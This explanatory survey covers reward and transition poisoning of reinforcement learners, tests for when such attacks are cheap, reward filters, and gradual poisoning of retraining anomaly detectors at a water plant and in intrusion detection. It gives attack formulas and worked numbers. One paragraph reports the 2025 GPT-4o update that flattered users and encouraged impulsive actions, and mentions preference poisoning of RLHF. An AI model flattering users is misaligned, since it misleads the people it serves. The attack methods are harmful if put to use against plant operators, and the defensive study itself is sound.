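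*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies attackers who alter either the rewards or the transition probabilities. The attacker knows how the environment works but not which learning algorithm the controller uses. The attacker tries to make the target policy's average reward exceed that of every other policy by at least ε.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to compare the target policy with policies that differ from it in a single state. Checking every policy would be impossible for most tasks. A task with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ policies, but only 100 of them differ from the target in a single state.

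For an attack on rewards, this gives a simple formula. The attacker leaves the target actions alone and lowers the reward for every other action a in state s by

(average reward with a in s − average reward of the target policy + ε) / share of time spent in s

or by nothing if the result is negative. For example, suppose that switching to action a raises the average reward by 0.02, the required margin is 0.01, and the controller spends 10% of its time in that state. The penalty is then 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3. Rare states need larger penalties because each penalty affects the average less often.

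Leaving the rewards for the target actions unchanged also reduces the total change the attacker must make in the long run. In the earlier example with two states, where staying earned 1 and moving earned 0, the smallest change to the recorded data lowered the reward for staying by 1 and raised the reward for moving by 1. Against a controller that is still learning, the same attack changes the reward by 1 at every step, forever. If the attacker instead lowers only the reward for staying, from 1 to −1, each stay requires a change of 2 and each move requires none. If the controller stays in only 100 of the first 10,000 steps, the changes add up to 200 instead of 10,000.

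Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the average size of the attacker's changes per step tends to zero for any learner whose total loss relative to the best policy grows more slowly than time, because such a learner takes fewer and fewer non-target actions. In simulations with four states, the average change per step also became small over time for attacks that altered only non-target actions, but stayed about the same for attacks designed for recorded data.

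Transition attacks work in a similar way, by making non-target actions more likely to lead to a bad state. They are impossible if every state gives the same reward, because then it makes no difference where an action leads. In the four-state example, reward attacks worked for every margin tested, but transition attacks failed for margins above 0.85.

An attacker may be able to do both. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, an extended version of the same work, also cover learners that discount future rewards, and calculate which kind of change is more efficient. Moving probability from a good next state to the worst one is the better choice if

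γ × C_r × (value of the good state − value of the worst state) > 2 C_p

where C_r and C_p are the attacker's costs per unit of change to rewards and probabilities. With γ = 0.9, C_r = 1, C_p = 3 and a difference in value of 10, the left side is 9 and the right side is 6, so opening the window is cheaper than falsifying the reward.

### A test for cheap attacks

All these attacks depend on the task as well as the attacker. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, ICML, 2026) gives an exact test for one class of tasks, linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, a list of numbers called features describes each action in each state. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the transition probabilities are also linear in them. Tasks described by a table with a separate entry for every state and action are a special case.

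The test is defined for no-regret learners, whose total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes T. A task is attackable if, for any such learner, an attacker can enforce the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes at a total cost that is sublinear in T, meaning that the average cost per episode tends to zero. For example, a total cost of 10√T averages 0.1 per episode over 10,000 episodes and 0.01 over a million.

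To apply the test, the attacker looks for altered reward weights θ† that give the target policy π† the largest possible lead ε:

maximize ε subject to

Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a

φ(s, π†(s)) · θ† = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ

‖θ†‖ ≤ √d

Here φ is the list of features, d is its length, θ contains the true weights and Q† is the Q-value under the altered rewards. The conditions apply at every stage of an episode, but the first two apply only in states that the target policy visits. The second condition leaves the target policy's rewards unaltered, so the attacker changes nothing while the controller follows that policy. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. An attack that needs little total change to the rewards exists exactly when the largest ε is positive.

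A heater with three settings shows how the test works. The controller chooses a setting once. "Off" has features (1, 0), "full power" has (0, 1), and "half power", the attacker's target, has (0.5, 0.5). Suppose the true rewards are 0.4 for off and 0.8 for full power. The reward for half power is then 0.6.

The reward for half power is always the average of the other two rewards, whatever weights the attacker chooses. For it to stay at 0.6, the other two must add up to 1.2, so at least one of them is 0.6 or more. The attacker's best option is to set both to 0.6, but then half power has no lead and the controller has no reason to prefer it.

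Now suppose each setting has its own independent reward, with features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The attacker can leave the reward for half power at 0.6 and lower the other two to 0, so half power leads by 0.6. This means lowering the reward by 0.4 or 0.8 whenever the controller tries another setting, and changing nothing once it settles on half power.

The linear version blocks the attack because it always values half power as the average of the other two settings. For the same reason, it can't learn that half power is best even when it is.

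A negative result also means only that at least one no-regret learner resists attacks that make only small total changes to the rewards. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that fits linear values. On the same heater, the attack could still succeed against a learner that ignored the linear structure and kept a separate estimate for each setting.

The test also connects with the thresholds of Zhang and colleagues. With a limit Δ on each change in place of the limit on the weights, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues obtain a lead of

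2(Δ − Δ₃) / (1 + γ)

In the row of five positions, this is about 0.07 for Δ = 0.2 and −0.03 for Δ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues' attacks still worked at Δ = 0.1. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because their learner kept taking random actions at a fixed rate and so wasn't a no-regret learner.

### Applying the test to neural networks

Most real tasks aren't linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also tested their theory on three simulated control tasks, training neural networks to find features that made each task approximately linear. For each task, they collected 100 sets of features that the test classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust, then attacked the learner for up to 20,000 episodes.

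| Task | Attack reached its goal when the test predicted "vulnerable" | Attack missed its goal when the test predicted "robust" |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged running robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car climbing a hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test's predictions were usually right, but the attack succeeded in 7 to 12% of the cases that the test classified as robust. An operator who relied on the test would therefore sometimes treat a vulnerable case as robust, which is more dangerous than the opposite mistake.

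The result also depended on the learned features, and because training is partly random, the same task could be classified as vulnerable after one training run and robust after the next. The test therefore describes a particular set of features, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that it may guarantee nothing about the original task. An operator could test several sets of features and treat a single "vulnerable" result as a warning, but even if every result were "robust", that wouldn't prove the original task is robust.

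The graphs show how close the victim's policy is to the target by comparing the two networks' weights. Like the parameters in Russo and Proutiere's experiments, these weights may be a poor guide to behaviour.

The theorem also assumes a white-box attacker. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe a black-box attack in which the attacker first estimates the missing information. The total attack cost is still sublinear, growing roughly as T^(3/4), but this result requires further assumptions about the learner and the states it visits. Another attack might still work if this one fails its own checks.

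### Filtering suspicious rewards

A controller can also try to recognise false rewards before it learns from them. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) simulated such a defence in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* for a reconfigurable radio surface, a panel of small elements that redirect radio signals around obstacles. The surface is part of a network that shares a frequency band with licensed users and must not interfere with them.

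The controller chooses how the transmitter aims its signal and how each element of the panel shifts the signal's phase. The panel can also amplify signals when it has harvested enough energy. The reward is the total data rate of the network's receivers, minus a penalty for amplifying without enough energy.

The simulated attacker waits until the controller's recent rewards exceed a threshold, then either reverses the reward's sign or multiplies the reward by a factor below 1. Good actions therefore look bad or mediocre. Raising the threshold made the attack less harmful, because the attacker intervened less often. At a threshold of 1.8, shrinking the reward did more damage than reversing its sign. When the factor varied randomly between 0.3 and 0.9, performance was lower and less steady than with a fixed factor, but the controller still learned.

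The defence first limits every reward to the range from −2 to 2. It then discards any reward that is more than a set number of standard deviations, normally two, from the average of recently accepted rewards. The researchers assume that the first ten rewards are clean and use them to start the average.

Tashman and Cherkaoui tested the defence against inverted rewards with a threshold of 0.5. The defended controller reached a higher and steadier data rate than the undefended one, and the stricter limit of one standard deviation also worked well. They show this recovery only in a graph and do not state how much of the lost data rate the defence restored.

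They expect the filter to work against many kinds of manipulation, but it probably works better against inversion than against scaling. Suppose accepted rewards average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. An inverted reward of −1.5 is ten standard deviations from the average, so the filter discards it. If the attacker instead multiplies the reward by 0.7, it becomes 1.05, which is only 1.5 standard deviations from the average, so the filter accepts it. More rewards like it gradually lower the average. The moving average in the earlier thermometer example followed the drift in the same way.

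The filter also removes some of the controller's best experiences, because the attacker inverts rewards when the controller is doing well. Discarding these rewards stops the controller from learning that the actions are bad, but it still doesn't learn that they are good. The filter can discard real improvements too. In the example above, a new action that earned 2.2 would count as 2 after clipping, which the filter would accept under the limit of two standard deviations but discard under the stricter limit of one.

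On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. All the feedback was apparently genuine, so a filter for false rewards would not have prevented the problem. In the company's early assessment, this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Offline evaluations and trials with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release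 test for sycophancy. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. Attackers could also try to cause a shift in behaviour on purpose, for example by reversing recorded preferences between pairs of answers, which Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*.

### Learning despite corruption

Instead of identifying false rewards, a learner can allow for a certain amount of corruption. Researchers measure how well this works by regret, the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the learner actually earned:

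Regret(T) = T × (average reward of the best policy) − (total true reward earned)

Without corruption, good learners keep regret to roughly √T, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2022), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a learner with a finite number of states can keep it to roughly

√T + C

where C is the total amount of corruption, even if the learner doesn't know C in advance. The result covers altered transitions as well as altered rewards. Over 10,000 nights of heating, √T is 100. If C is 50, the bound is 150, or 0.015 per night. If an attacker causes corruption of 0.1 every night, C is 1,000 and the bound is 1,100, or 0.11 per night. The average loss then no longer tends to zero, however long the controller learns.

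No learner can fully avoid the dependence on C. Suppose one heating programme is really worth 0.5 more per night than another, and an attacker swaps their rewards for the first 100 nights. A learner with no other information can't distinguish this from a building where the other programme really is better, so in one of the two cases it will lose reward in proportion to the corruption.

### What robust estimation does

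A controller can allow for corruption by widening the range of possible values for each action's average reward. If it has tried an action N times and the total change to the rewards is at most C, corruption shifts the average by at most C / N. With C = 60, the shift is at most 0.6 after 100 tries and 0.1 after 600. The controller adds this margin to the usual allowance for random noise and keeps trying an action as long as it could still be the best.

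Suppose starting the heating early gives a reward of 0.8 a night, starting late gives 0.5, and an attacker subtracts 0.6 from the reward whenever the controller starts early. Starting early then appears to give 0.2. A controller that allows for C = 60 adds 60 / N to this after N early starts. After 100 early starts, its upper estimate is 0.8 and the attacker has subtracted a total of 60. If the attacker can subtract no more, later rewards are correct and the upper estimate stays at 0.8.

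The upper estimate for starting late is 0.5 + 60 / M after M late starts, which falls to 0.8 after 200. Ignoring noise, the controller therefore starts late on at most about 200 nights and loses up to 0.3 × 200 = 60. It can lose the same amount even if nobody attacks, because it still has to rule out an attack.

The protection can fail if the attacker can change the rewards by a larger total than the controller allows for. After 200 early starts, with changes totalling 120, the upper estimate for starting early has fallen to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the controller then settles on starting late.

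Other robust methods give extreme rewards less influence. If ten rewards are all 1 and an attacker changes one to −9, the average falls to 0 but the median is still 1. The median doesn't help if the attacker lowers all ten rewards by 0.1. It can also hide a real danger, such as a heating programme that works well on nine nights but lets the pipes freeze on the tenth.

Designers can also train a learner on attacks, though this doesn't guarantee that it will withstand them. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested this approach on bandit tasks. In one set of tests, a learner trained against non-adaptive attacks had a total regret of about 14 under such attacks, but 40 to 45 under adaptive ones. Training against adaptive attacks reduced regret under adaptive attacks to about 22, but raised it under non-adaptive attacks to about 20.

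### When the bound holds and the building is cold

A correct regret bound can still guarantee very little, depending largely on how it counts corruption. Suppose a learner that makes no allowance for corruption tries the early start on 100 of 10,000 nights and then settles on starting late. The attacker has altered 100 rewards by a total of 60, while the controller has lost 0.3 on each of the other 9,900 nights, or 2,970 in all.

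The √T + C bound by Wei, Dann and Zimmert doesn't rule out such an attack against a robust learner, because C counts the largest change the attacker had ready for any action each night, whether or not the controller took that action. The attacker was ready to subtract 0.6 every night, so C is 6,000 and the bound is 6,100. The controller could lose at most 3,000 even if it started late every night, so the bound allows the worst possible behaviour. If C counted only the changes actually made, it would be 60, and the bound of 160 would seem to rule out the attack. Rakhsha and colleagues and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues describe attacks that need little corruption, but they count only the changes the attacker actually makes, so their results don't contradict the bound.

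The constants hidden in the bound grow with the number of states and actions, so for a building with many sensors, the bound may exceed the largest possible loss for the first several years, even without an attack.

Regret also adds up losses regardless of when they occur. A total of 100 over 10,000 nights could mean a loss of 0.01 every night, which nobody would notice, or a loss of 1 on each of the 100 coldest nights. An operator who needs to prevent the second outcome must set a separate limit on how cold the building may get on any night.

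## Gradual poisoning of anomaly detectors that keep retraining

An anomaly detector models normal data and raises an alarm when new data differ too much from that model. Waterworks and factories can use these detectors to catch false sensor readings. Normal readings change as pumps wear out and demand shifts, so operators retrain the detector on recent readings, usually leaving out any that raised an alarm.

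An attacker can exploit the retraining by sending slightly false readings. The detector accepts and learns from them, so slightly larger falsifications pass the next time. Shrunken rewards could get past the reward filter for the radio surface in the same way.

### A detector with a moving centre

The simplest detector of this kind stores a single number, the centre c, as its estimate of a normal reading. It accepts a reading x that lies within a distance τ of the centre, and then moves the centre slightly towards it:

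c ← c + η (x − c) if |x − c| ≤ τ

The detector rejects any other reading, raises an alarm and leaves the centre unchanged. The update rate η sets the weight of a single reading.

Suppose an attacker controls every reading. The most effective false reading is c + τ, the highest value that passes, and it moves the centre by ητ. With η = 0.01 and τ = 2, the centre moves by at most 0.02 per update, so a shift of 10 takes at least 500 updates, or about three weeks of hourly readings. If the attacker only needs a reading of 10 above normal to pass, the centre has to move by 8, which takes 400 updates.

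Now suppose that only a share f of the readings is false and the rest are honest. Let every honest reading be 0, which is also where the centre starts. A false reading moves the centre up by ητ, and an honest one moves it back by ηc. The average change per update is

η [ f τ − (1 − f) c ]

This is zero when c = f τ / (1 − f). With f = 0.2, the average shift therefore settles at 0.5 however long the attack lasts, and a reading of 10 never passes.

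When f is above one half, the formula gives a shift larger than τ. Before the centre shifts that far, it moves more than τ away from the honest readings, and the detector starts to reject them. With f = 0.6, this happens after about 275 readings. The detector then learns only from the attacker, and because no honest readings pull the centre back, the shift has no limit.

The share of false readings has to stay low in every period, not just on average over the year. If the attacker controls the sensor for 101 updates in a row, a little over four days of hourly readings, the centre moves by 2.02 and the detector starts rejecting honest readings. This is behavioural drift because it continues after the attacker leaves. The constant alarms would alert the operator, so a careful attacker would stop before that point.

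This illustration ignores noise. In practice, honest readings vary, and a detector whose centre has moved up rejects more of the low ones than the high ones. The remaining honest readings pull the centre back less, so the real shift would be somewhat larger than 0.5.

### Two studies of one water plant

Neural-network detectors have no single centre, so no such simple bound applies and researchers have to test them. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) concluded in *Can't Boil This Frog* that a neural detector for a water plant was resilient to all ten attacks they tried. But Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that they had poisoned a very similar detector.

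Both studies used data from SWaT, a small research water treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The dataset contains readings taken every second from 51 sensors, pumps and valves, over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. In a typical attack, a sensor falsely reports that a full tank is low, so the plant keeps filling it until it overflows.

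The detector in both studies was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. Kravchik and colleagues calculated

g = min over recent time steps of ( max over signals of | reconstruction − reading | )

and raised an alarm when g exceeded a threshold. The minimum means that a brief spike does not trigger the alarm, because the error has to stay above the threshold for several time steps.

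The simulated attacker was also largely the same: a white-box attacker who controlled a sensor and knew when the detector would retrain. The plant's controller and the detector received the same false readings, and only readings that raised no alarm entered the training data. The attacker had to find a series of false readings that would make the detector accept the planned attack, without causing alarms on those readings or on normal data.

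Both studies used the same two algorithms to find the false readings. One interpolates between the normal signal and the planned attack, and takes the largest step the detector accepts before it retrains. The other, back-gradient optimization, works backwards through the training process to estimate how a small change in the false readings would affect the detector's error on the planned attack. The studies differed mainly in the attacks and in how the researchers prepared the data, so their opposite results don't come from a better algorithm.

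| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, as recorded in the plant | Seven, simulated on clean recordings |
| False values | Often far outside the range seen in training | Changed by at most the width of the normal range |
| Signals in the model | Two, later four for some attacks | Three or four |
| Time steps per input | 2 | 2 to 30 |
| Result | No attack passed at full size | Every attack passed in at least one setting |

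In one of the recorded attacks, a water-level sensor showed 1.814 on a scale where the highest level in training was 1. When Kravchik and Shabtai reduced the size of the attacks, four of the ten passed the detector. One of the four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold of 0.2, but it failed when they lowered the threshold to 0.1. Adding two related signals to the model stopped the other three.

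A detector with more signals isn't necessarily safe. In the 2021 study, two of those three attacks succeeded against a detector that used the same four signals, the same threshold and inputs of the same length, so the number of signals can't explain the different results.

The data are a more likely explanation. During an attack, the recordings contain only the false values, not the true water level. In the 2020 study, the researchers started from the false values and worked back to data the detector would accept. For the later study, they tried to reconstruct the true levels, judged the results too imprecise, and simulated the attacks on clean data instead. They also scaled the data differently and trained the detector to a smaller error. Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

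Kravchik and colleagues ran tests on artificial wave-shaped signals ranging from −0.5 to 0.5, and the results support the idea that the location of the false values matters. They used back-gradient optimization and could make the detector accept a change of up to 0.9 at the bottom of the wave, where the false values stayed mostly within the normal range. The limit was 0.4 at the top, where any increase went outside that range. A detector can therefore resist a water level it has never seen and still learn to accept an ordinary level at the wrong time, which may be enough to make a tank overflow.

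### What made poisoning harder

The number of poisoned sequences that an attacker needed in the 2021 study depended strongly on how many time steps the detector examined at once. These are the results for the interpolation algorithm:

| Simulated attack on a water-level reading | Threshold | Sequences needed, 2 time steps | Sequences needed, 30 time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 3, slow rise | 0.1 | 1 | 8 |
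| No. 7, jump to a very high level | 0.2 | 1 | 15 |
| No. 16, slow fall | 0.1 | 3 | Failed |
| No. 31, jump to a low level | 0.1 | 11 | 39 |
| No. 32, jump to a very high level | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| No. 33, sudden jump | 0.2 | 2 | 19 |
| No. 36, jump to a very low level | 0.2 | 1 | 32 |

"Failed" means the algorithm found no solution within 300 attempts. Back-gradient optimization, the more sophisticated method, did no better overall on the plant data. It failed on attack 31 in every setting.

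The two slow attacks were the easiest to hide at a threshold of 0.2, where one or two poisoned sequences were enough to hide them at any input length. The detector's error on these attacks was low from the start, so the researchers repeated the tests at 0.1. Lower thresholds generally made poisoning harder. On the SWaT data, the threshold could go down to 0.05 without causing false alarms, but a plant that changes more than SWaT did during the recording might need a higher one.

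When the detector examined more time steps at once, its average F1 score for finding attacks fell only slightly, from 0.846 with one time step to 0.824 with 40.

A third defence ran two detectors together, one with inputs of two time steps and one with 22, and raised an alarm if either did. To hide a change of 0.5 in an artificial signal, the attacker needed eight poisoned sequences against the short-input detector alone, five against the long-input detector alone, and 62 against both together. Kravchik and colleagues didn't test this combination on the plant data.

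A single attempt on the artificial signals took 28 to 84 seconds to calculate, which the researchers considered too slow for poisoning in real time. An attacker could do the calculations in advance, but would need a copy of the detector and a good forecast of the plant's normal readings. Neither study tested the attack on the running plant.

### Attack data in the training archive

Archived data can also corrupt a detector. For example, an operator might forget to label the hours of an old attack and later train a new detector on them as if they were normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested how this affects 11 detectors, again with SWaT data. Each detector was trained once on a fixed dataset, so the study did not test gradual retraining.

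The researchers contaminated the training data by adding randomly chosen attack readings, adding the attack readings closest to the normal average, or adding small random errors to normal readings. The added or altered readings equalled 1, 3, 5 or 10% of the number of clean training readings. They set each detector's alarm threshold on separate, correctly labelled data. The table gives the F1 score after clean training and the largest drop in that score under any contamination.

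| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1, clean | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstructs 30 consecutive readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Compares density with that around its neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Compares angles to nearby readings | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstructs a single reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Measures distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
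| Support vector machine | Draws a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Measures distance from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based detector | Checks how rare each value is | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based detector | Measures distance to clusters | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Counts the random cuts needed to isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |
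| Minimum covariance determinant | Measures distance from a centre that excludes outliers | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The detectors with the best clean scores were among the most fragile. Adding 1% of random attack readings cut the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 0.848 to about 0.335. This detector raises an alarm when a reading is too far from its fifth-nearest training reading. If the training data contain five readings from an attack, other readings from the same attack have close neighbours and look normal. PCA and the histogram-based detector summarise the whole dataset, so a few bad readings affect them less.

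The experiment may exaggerate the damage. For most detectors, the researchers assigned individual readings to the training and test data at random, so two readings taken a second apart could be split between them. At 1%, the contamination added about 2,800 attack readings to the training data, roughly one in 20 of the attack readings in the dataset. Many test readings therefore had an almost identical reading in the contaminated training data, which would not be the case for a new kind of attack.

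Contaminated training data did not worsen the isolation forest's performance, but even with clean training data it missed 42% of the attack readings, compared with 31% for PCA and 20% for the LSTM autoencoder.

Random errors in normal readings did little harm to any detector, but the errors were small, with a standard deviation only 15% of each signal's standard deviation. They also had no consistent direction, unlike the false readings that move a detector's centre step by step.

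PCA can still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack, despite its stability in this test. Ozbek and colleagues cite work from 2009 in which Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned PCA-based detectors by shifting what the detectors had learned as normal. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most and treats departures from those directions as suspicious. Suppose two signals normally vary together with a variance of 4 along one direction and almost none across it, and the detector keeps only the main direction. If an attacker places 10% of the readings at a distance d across it, those readings add a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × d² in the attacker's direction. Once d exceeds about 6.7, this is more than 4, and the attacker's direction becomes the main one. Randomly chosen attack readings point in many directions, which may be why they had so little effect.

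### Colluders who imitate drift

A single poisoned sensor stands out if its neighbours are honest. In crowd-sensing, where volunteers' phones report measurements such as temperature or traffic speed, an attacker can control many of the sources. Banerjee, Giannetsos and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning for Trustworthy IoT*, describe colluding devices that imitate concept drift. At time t, each one reports

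min( true value + δ t + noise, T )

where δ is a small step and T is the value the attackers want the system to believe. With a true temperature of 20 °C, a target of 25 °C and a step of 0.05 °C, the colluders reach their target after 100 reports.

This system has no reliable labels, so it groups the reports into clusters, labels one legitimate and the other malicious, and trains a classifier on these labels. It forms new clusters when new reports conflict too much with its current model. If it re-clusters too often, it adapts to the attackers' reports, but if it does so too rarely, it classifies legitimate reports as malicious when the temperature really falls from 30 °C by day to 16 °C at night.

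In a simulation with 250 drivers, honest speed reports averaged 16 with a standard deviation of 2. Clustering separated colluders from honest drivers almost perfectly when the colluders' average report differed from the honest average by more than 15%, even if 45% of the drivers colluded. Accuracy was at least 60% when the difference was about 10%, but it fell to about 50%, no better than chance, when the two groups reported almost the same speeds.

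The classifiers had similar trouble. When 40% of the drivers colluded and their average differed by less than 15%, three of the four were right about 60% of the time, and naive Bayes was right less than 40% of the time.

False reports that are this hard to detect do little harm at first. If 40% of drivers report speeds 10% too high, the average rises from 16 to 16.64. The colluders can then report speeds 10% above the new average, and do the same each round. As long as the system keeps the honest reports, the average settles at about 17.1, for the same reason that the moving centre settles when fewer than half of the readings are false. But if the system mislabels the honest cluster as malicious and discards it, that limit no longer applies. Banerjee and colleagues tested fixed differences between the groups, not drift over many rounds, so they didn't measure how often this would happen.

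*Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) presents a drift detector designed to be harder for attackers to mislead. A neural network maps each sample to 32 numbers and is trained to place samples of the same class close together and different classes far apart. The detector compares a new sample with the average of each known class, using both ordinary distance and a geometric measure intended to reflect how the class is distributed. When enough drifted samples accumulate, it creates a new class for them.

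They tested it on network traffic and web addresses. With no attack and two classes missing from training, it detected drifted network samples with an F1 score of 0.942, compared with 0.897 for the best competing method. With four classes missing, the scores were 0.813 and 0.704. The researchers then altered 5 to 25% of the samples to mislead the detector. They report that it remained stable with 20% altered, while the competing methods declined steeply, but they show the declines only in a graph.

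The attacker in the study knew the data and could query the system, but didn't know which defence it used. An attacker who did know could design samples to satisfy both distance measures. Creating new classes automatically is also risky, because a steady supply of similar false samples might form a new class. Someone would then have to decide whether that class is harmless.

### Intrusion detectors that retrain under attack

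Attackers change their methods whenever a network intrusion detector improves. This differs from poisoning in the strict sense because the attacker disguises malicious traffic to get past the current detector. That traffic later becomes training data, often with correct labels from a security analyst, so retraining is supposed to help the defender.

*Adversarial RL-based IDS for evolving data environment in 6LoWPAN*, by Pasikhani, Clark and Gope (2022), applied this idea to networks of low-power IoT devices. It combined drift detection and step-by-step retraining with a reinforcement-learning adversary, and covered black-box and grey-box attackers.

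In *Adapting Under Fire*, Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) had two learning agents, an attacker and a defender, take turns. The attacker altered malicious packets in ways that kept them working, such as changing the number of network hops they may take. The defender could retrain the detector on a random selection of labelled samples, request labels for the samples the detector was least sure about, replay a mixture of typical and unusual samples, or let the detector label new samples itself.

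Retraining helped on a standard dataset of office-type network traffic. One attacker reduced the detector's accuracy from 97.1% to 64.5% before the defender had adapted, and from 91.9% to 78.5% afterwards. On a dataset from a home IoT network, the same type of attacker reduced balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, from 97.6% to 68.5% before adaptation and from 86.1% to 68.0% afterwards. The second drop was smaller only because the detector was already less accurate when the new attack began, and it was no better under attack than before. The two other attackers on the IoT data produced the same pattern.

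Letting the detector label its own samples worked worst, and the defender used this option less and less as it learned. The drifting gas-sensor classifier's own confident mistakes caused the same problem. A few correct labels helped much more, and Rivas and colleagues recommend small random selections, even of about 20 samples, when time is short.

Rivas and Piplai (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested a network intrusion detector against four attackers in turn, retraining it after each attack. They rewarded each attacker for evading the detector and for making changes that differed from the other attackers' changes.

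| Attacker | Accuracy before attack | Just after attack | On mixed old and new data | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99.0% | 89.0% | 84.2% | 98.5% |
| Second | 96.2% | 34.8% | 60.4% | 92.2% |
| Third | 99.5% | 7.4% | 56.4% | 88.0% |
| Fourth | 94.5% | 4.3% | 44.7% | 92.4% |

Retraining restored most of the accuracy every time, but it didn't prepare the detector for the next attacker. An operator who tested the detector only after retraining would see scores of 88 to 98% and miss this weakness.

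A single attacker that keeps learning may be enough to cause this damage, although Rivas and Piplai attribute it to the variety of attackers. In another of their tests, one attacker had three turns in a row, and accuracy just after each attack was 88.8, 31.5 and 4.8%, almost the same decline as with different attackers. The attackers made small numerical changes directly to a packet's features, so some of the resulting packets might not work on a real network.

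### What the defences cost when the plant changes

Defences against gradual poisoning limit how fast or how far new data can change the detector. They also limit how well it follows real changes. If the normal level in a plant rises by v per update, the moving centre lags behind it by v/η. The detector keeps accepting readings only while this lag is at most τ, so the fastest real change it can follow is

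v = η τ

An attacker can move the centre at this same speed, so no choice of η and τ lets the detector follow a real change while preventing an equally fast false one.

**Slower updates** give the operator more time to notice an attack. Reducing η from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the minimum time for a shift of 10 from 500 to 5,000 hourly updates, or almost seven months. But the detector can follow a real change of only about 0.05 a day, down from 0.48. If the normal level rises by 0.1 a day in spring, the slower detector falls more than 2 behind after about four weeks and rejects every reading from then on. When only some readings are false, slower updates delay the final shift but don't reduce it. The formula f τ / (1 − f) doesn't contain η, so the centre still reaches 0.5 with f = 0.2.

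A smaller τ reduces the final shift, to 0.25 when τ is 1 instead of 2. But it also causes more false alarms from ordinary noise. With τ = 1, a sudden real change of 1.5, such as a new pump might cause, would leave the detector unable to adapt until someone reset it.

**Fixed reference data** are readings that someone has verified and that stay in the training set permanently. In the moving-centre example, they add a pull towards the verified value c₀:

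c ← c + η (x − c) + ρ (c₀ − c)

Even if every reading is false, the centre can't move further than ητ/ρ from c₀, no matter how long the attack lasts. With ρ = η = 0.01, this limit is 2. However, after a real change of 1.5, the centre moves only 0.75 and stays there. The operator therefore has to verify new reference data after every lasting change, and an attacker who is active then can corrupt the new reference.

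The water-plant studies give some evidence for both the benefit and the drawback of relying on older training data. Kravchik and Shabtai found that the number of poisoned sequences needed on artificial signals grew almost in proportion to the amount of original training data. But Kravchik and colleagues cite work by Zizzo and colleagues on two datasets recorded at different times from the same testbed. The testbed had changed so much between the recordings that a detector trained on the older data could become useless.

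Robust statistics such as the median, which can protect a learner from extreme rewards, also work for sensor readings. If 20% of the readings are false and all of them are too high, the median moves to the 62.5th percentile of the genuine readings. For normally distributed readings, that is a shift of 0.32 standard deviations, however extreme the false readings are. The shift grows to 0.97 standard deviations if 40% of the readings are false, and an attacker who controls more than half of them can put the median anywhere.

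After a sudden real change, though, the median of the last 1,000 hourly readings stays close to the old level for three weeks, until about half of the readings come from the new level. A robust detector can also flag a rare but normal condition as an error, such as a backup pump running 5% of the time. Robust methods are not always the most stable in practice, either. In tests by Ozbek and colleagues, the minimum covariance determinant, which deliberately excludes outliers, lost more of its F1 score than ordinary PCA did and had the lowest F1 score of all on clean data.

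**Delayed acceptance** means storing new readings for a while before the detector learns from them. If the delay is 30 days and a technician finds the false sensor on day 20, the operator can delete the bad readings before they affect the detector. If nobody finds it, the delay only postpones the attack by a month. The delay also keeps the detector a month out of date. If the river water entering a plant cools by 3 °C a month in autumn, a detector that tolerates a difference of 2 °C will raise alarms on correct readings.

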